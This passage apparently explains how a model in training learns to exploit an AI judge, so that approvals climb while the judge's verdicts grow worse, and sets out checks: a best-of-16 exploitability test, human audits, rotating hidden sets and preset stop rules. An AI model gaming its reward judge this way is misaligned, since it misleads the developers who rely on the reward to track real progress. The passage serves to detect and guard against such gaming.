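Approval rises throughout, so progress would look steady judging by the training reward. The MCC peaks at step 500, but that isn't necessarily the best place to stop. If approving a correct answer gains 1 point and approving a wrong one loses 3, the judge is already less useful at step 500 than at step 0. Its verdicts on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers total 34 points at step 0, 25 at step 500 and −45 at step 1,000.

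The developer can get an earlier warning by testing the judge before training starts. The initial model writes 16 justifications for each wrong answer, and the judge scores them all. If approval rises from 10% for a random justification to nearly 81% for the best one, the judge is easy to exploit through repeated attempts. If it rises only to 15%, the judge rejects all 16 justifications for most of the wrong answers, though training may still find justifications that the initial model would never write.

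People with the source material and plenty of time should judge a sample of the same answers, because a second AI judge may share the first one's errors. The developer also has to replace part of the hidden set regularly, because repeatedly adjusting a judge to do well on the same audit would make that audit unreliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on examples from 15 software directories agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those examples, but only 52% on the full set of 54 repositories.

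The developer should decide before training what result will stop the run, such as a ten-point rise in wrong approvals, confirmed by a second sample. If that happens, it can return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain the judge or give it better evidence before continuing.
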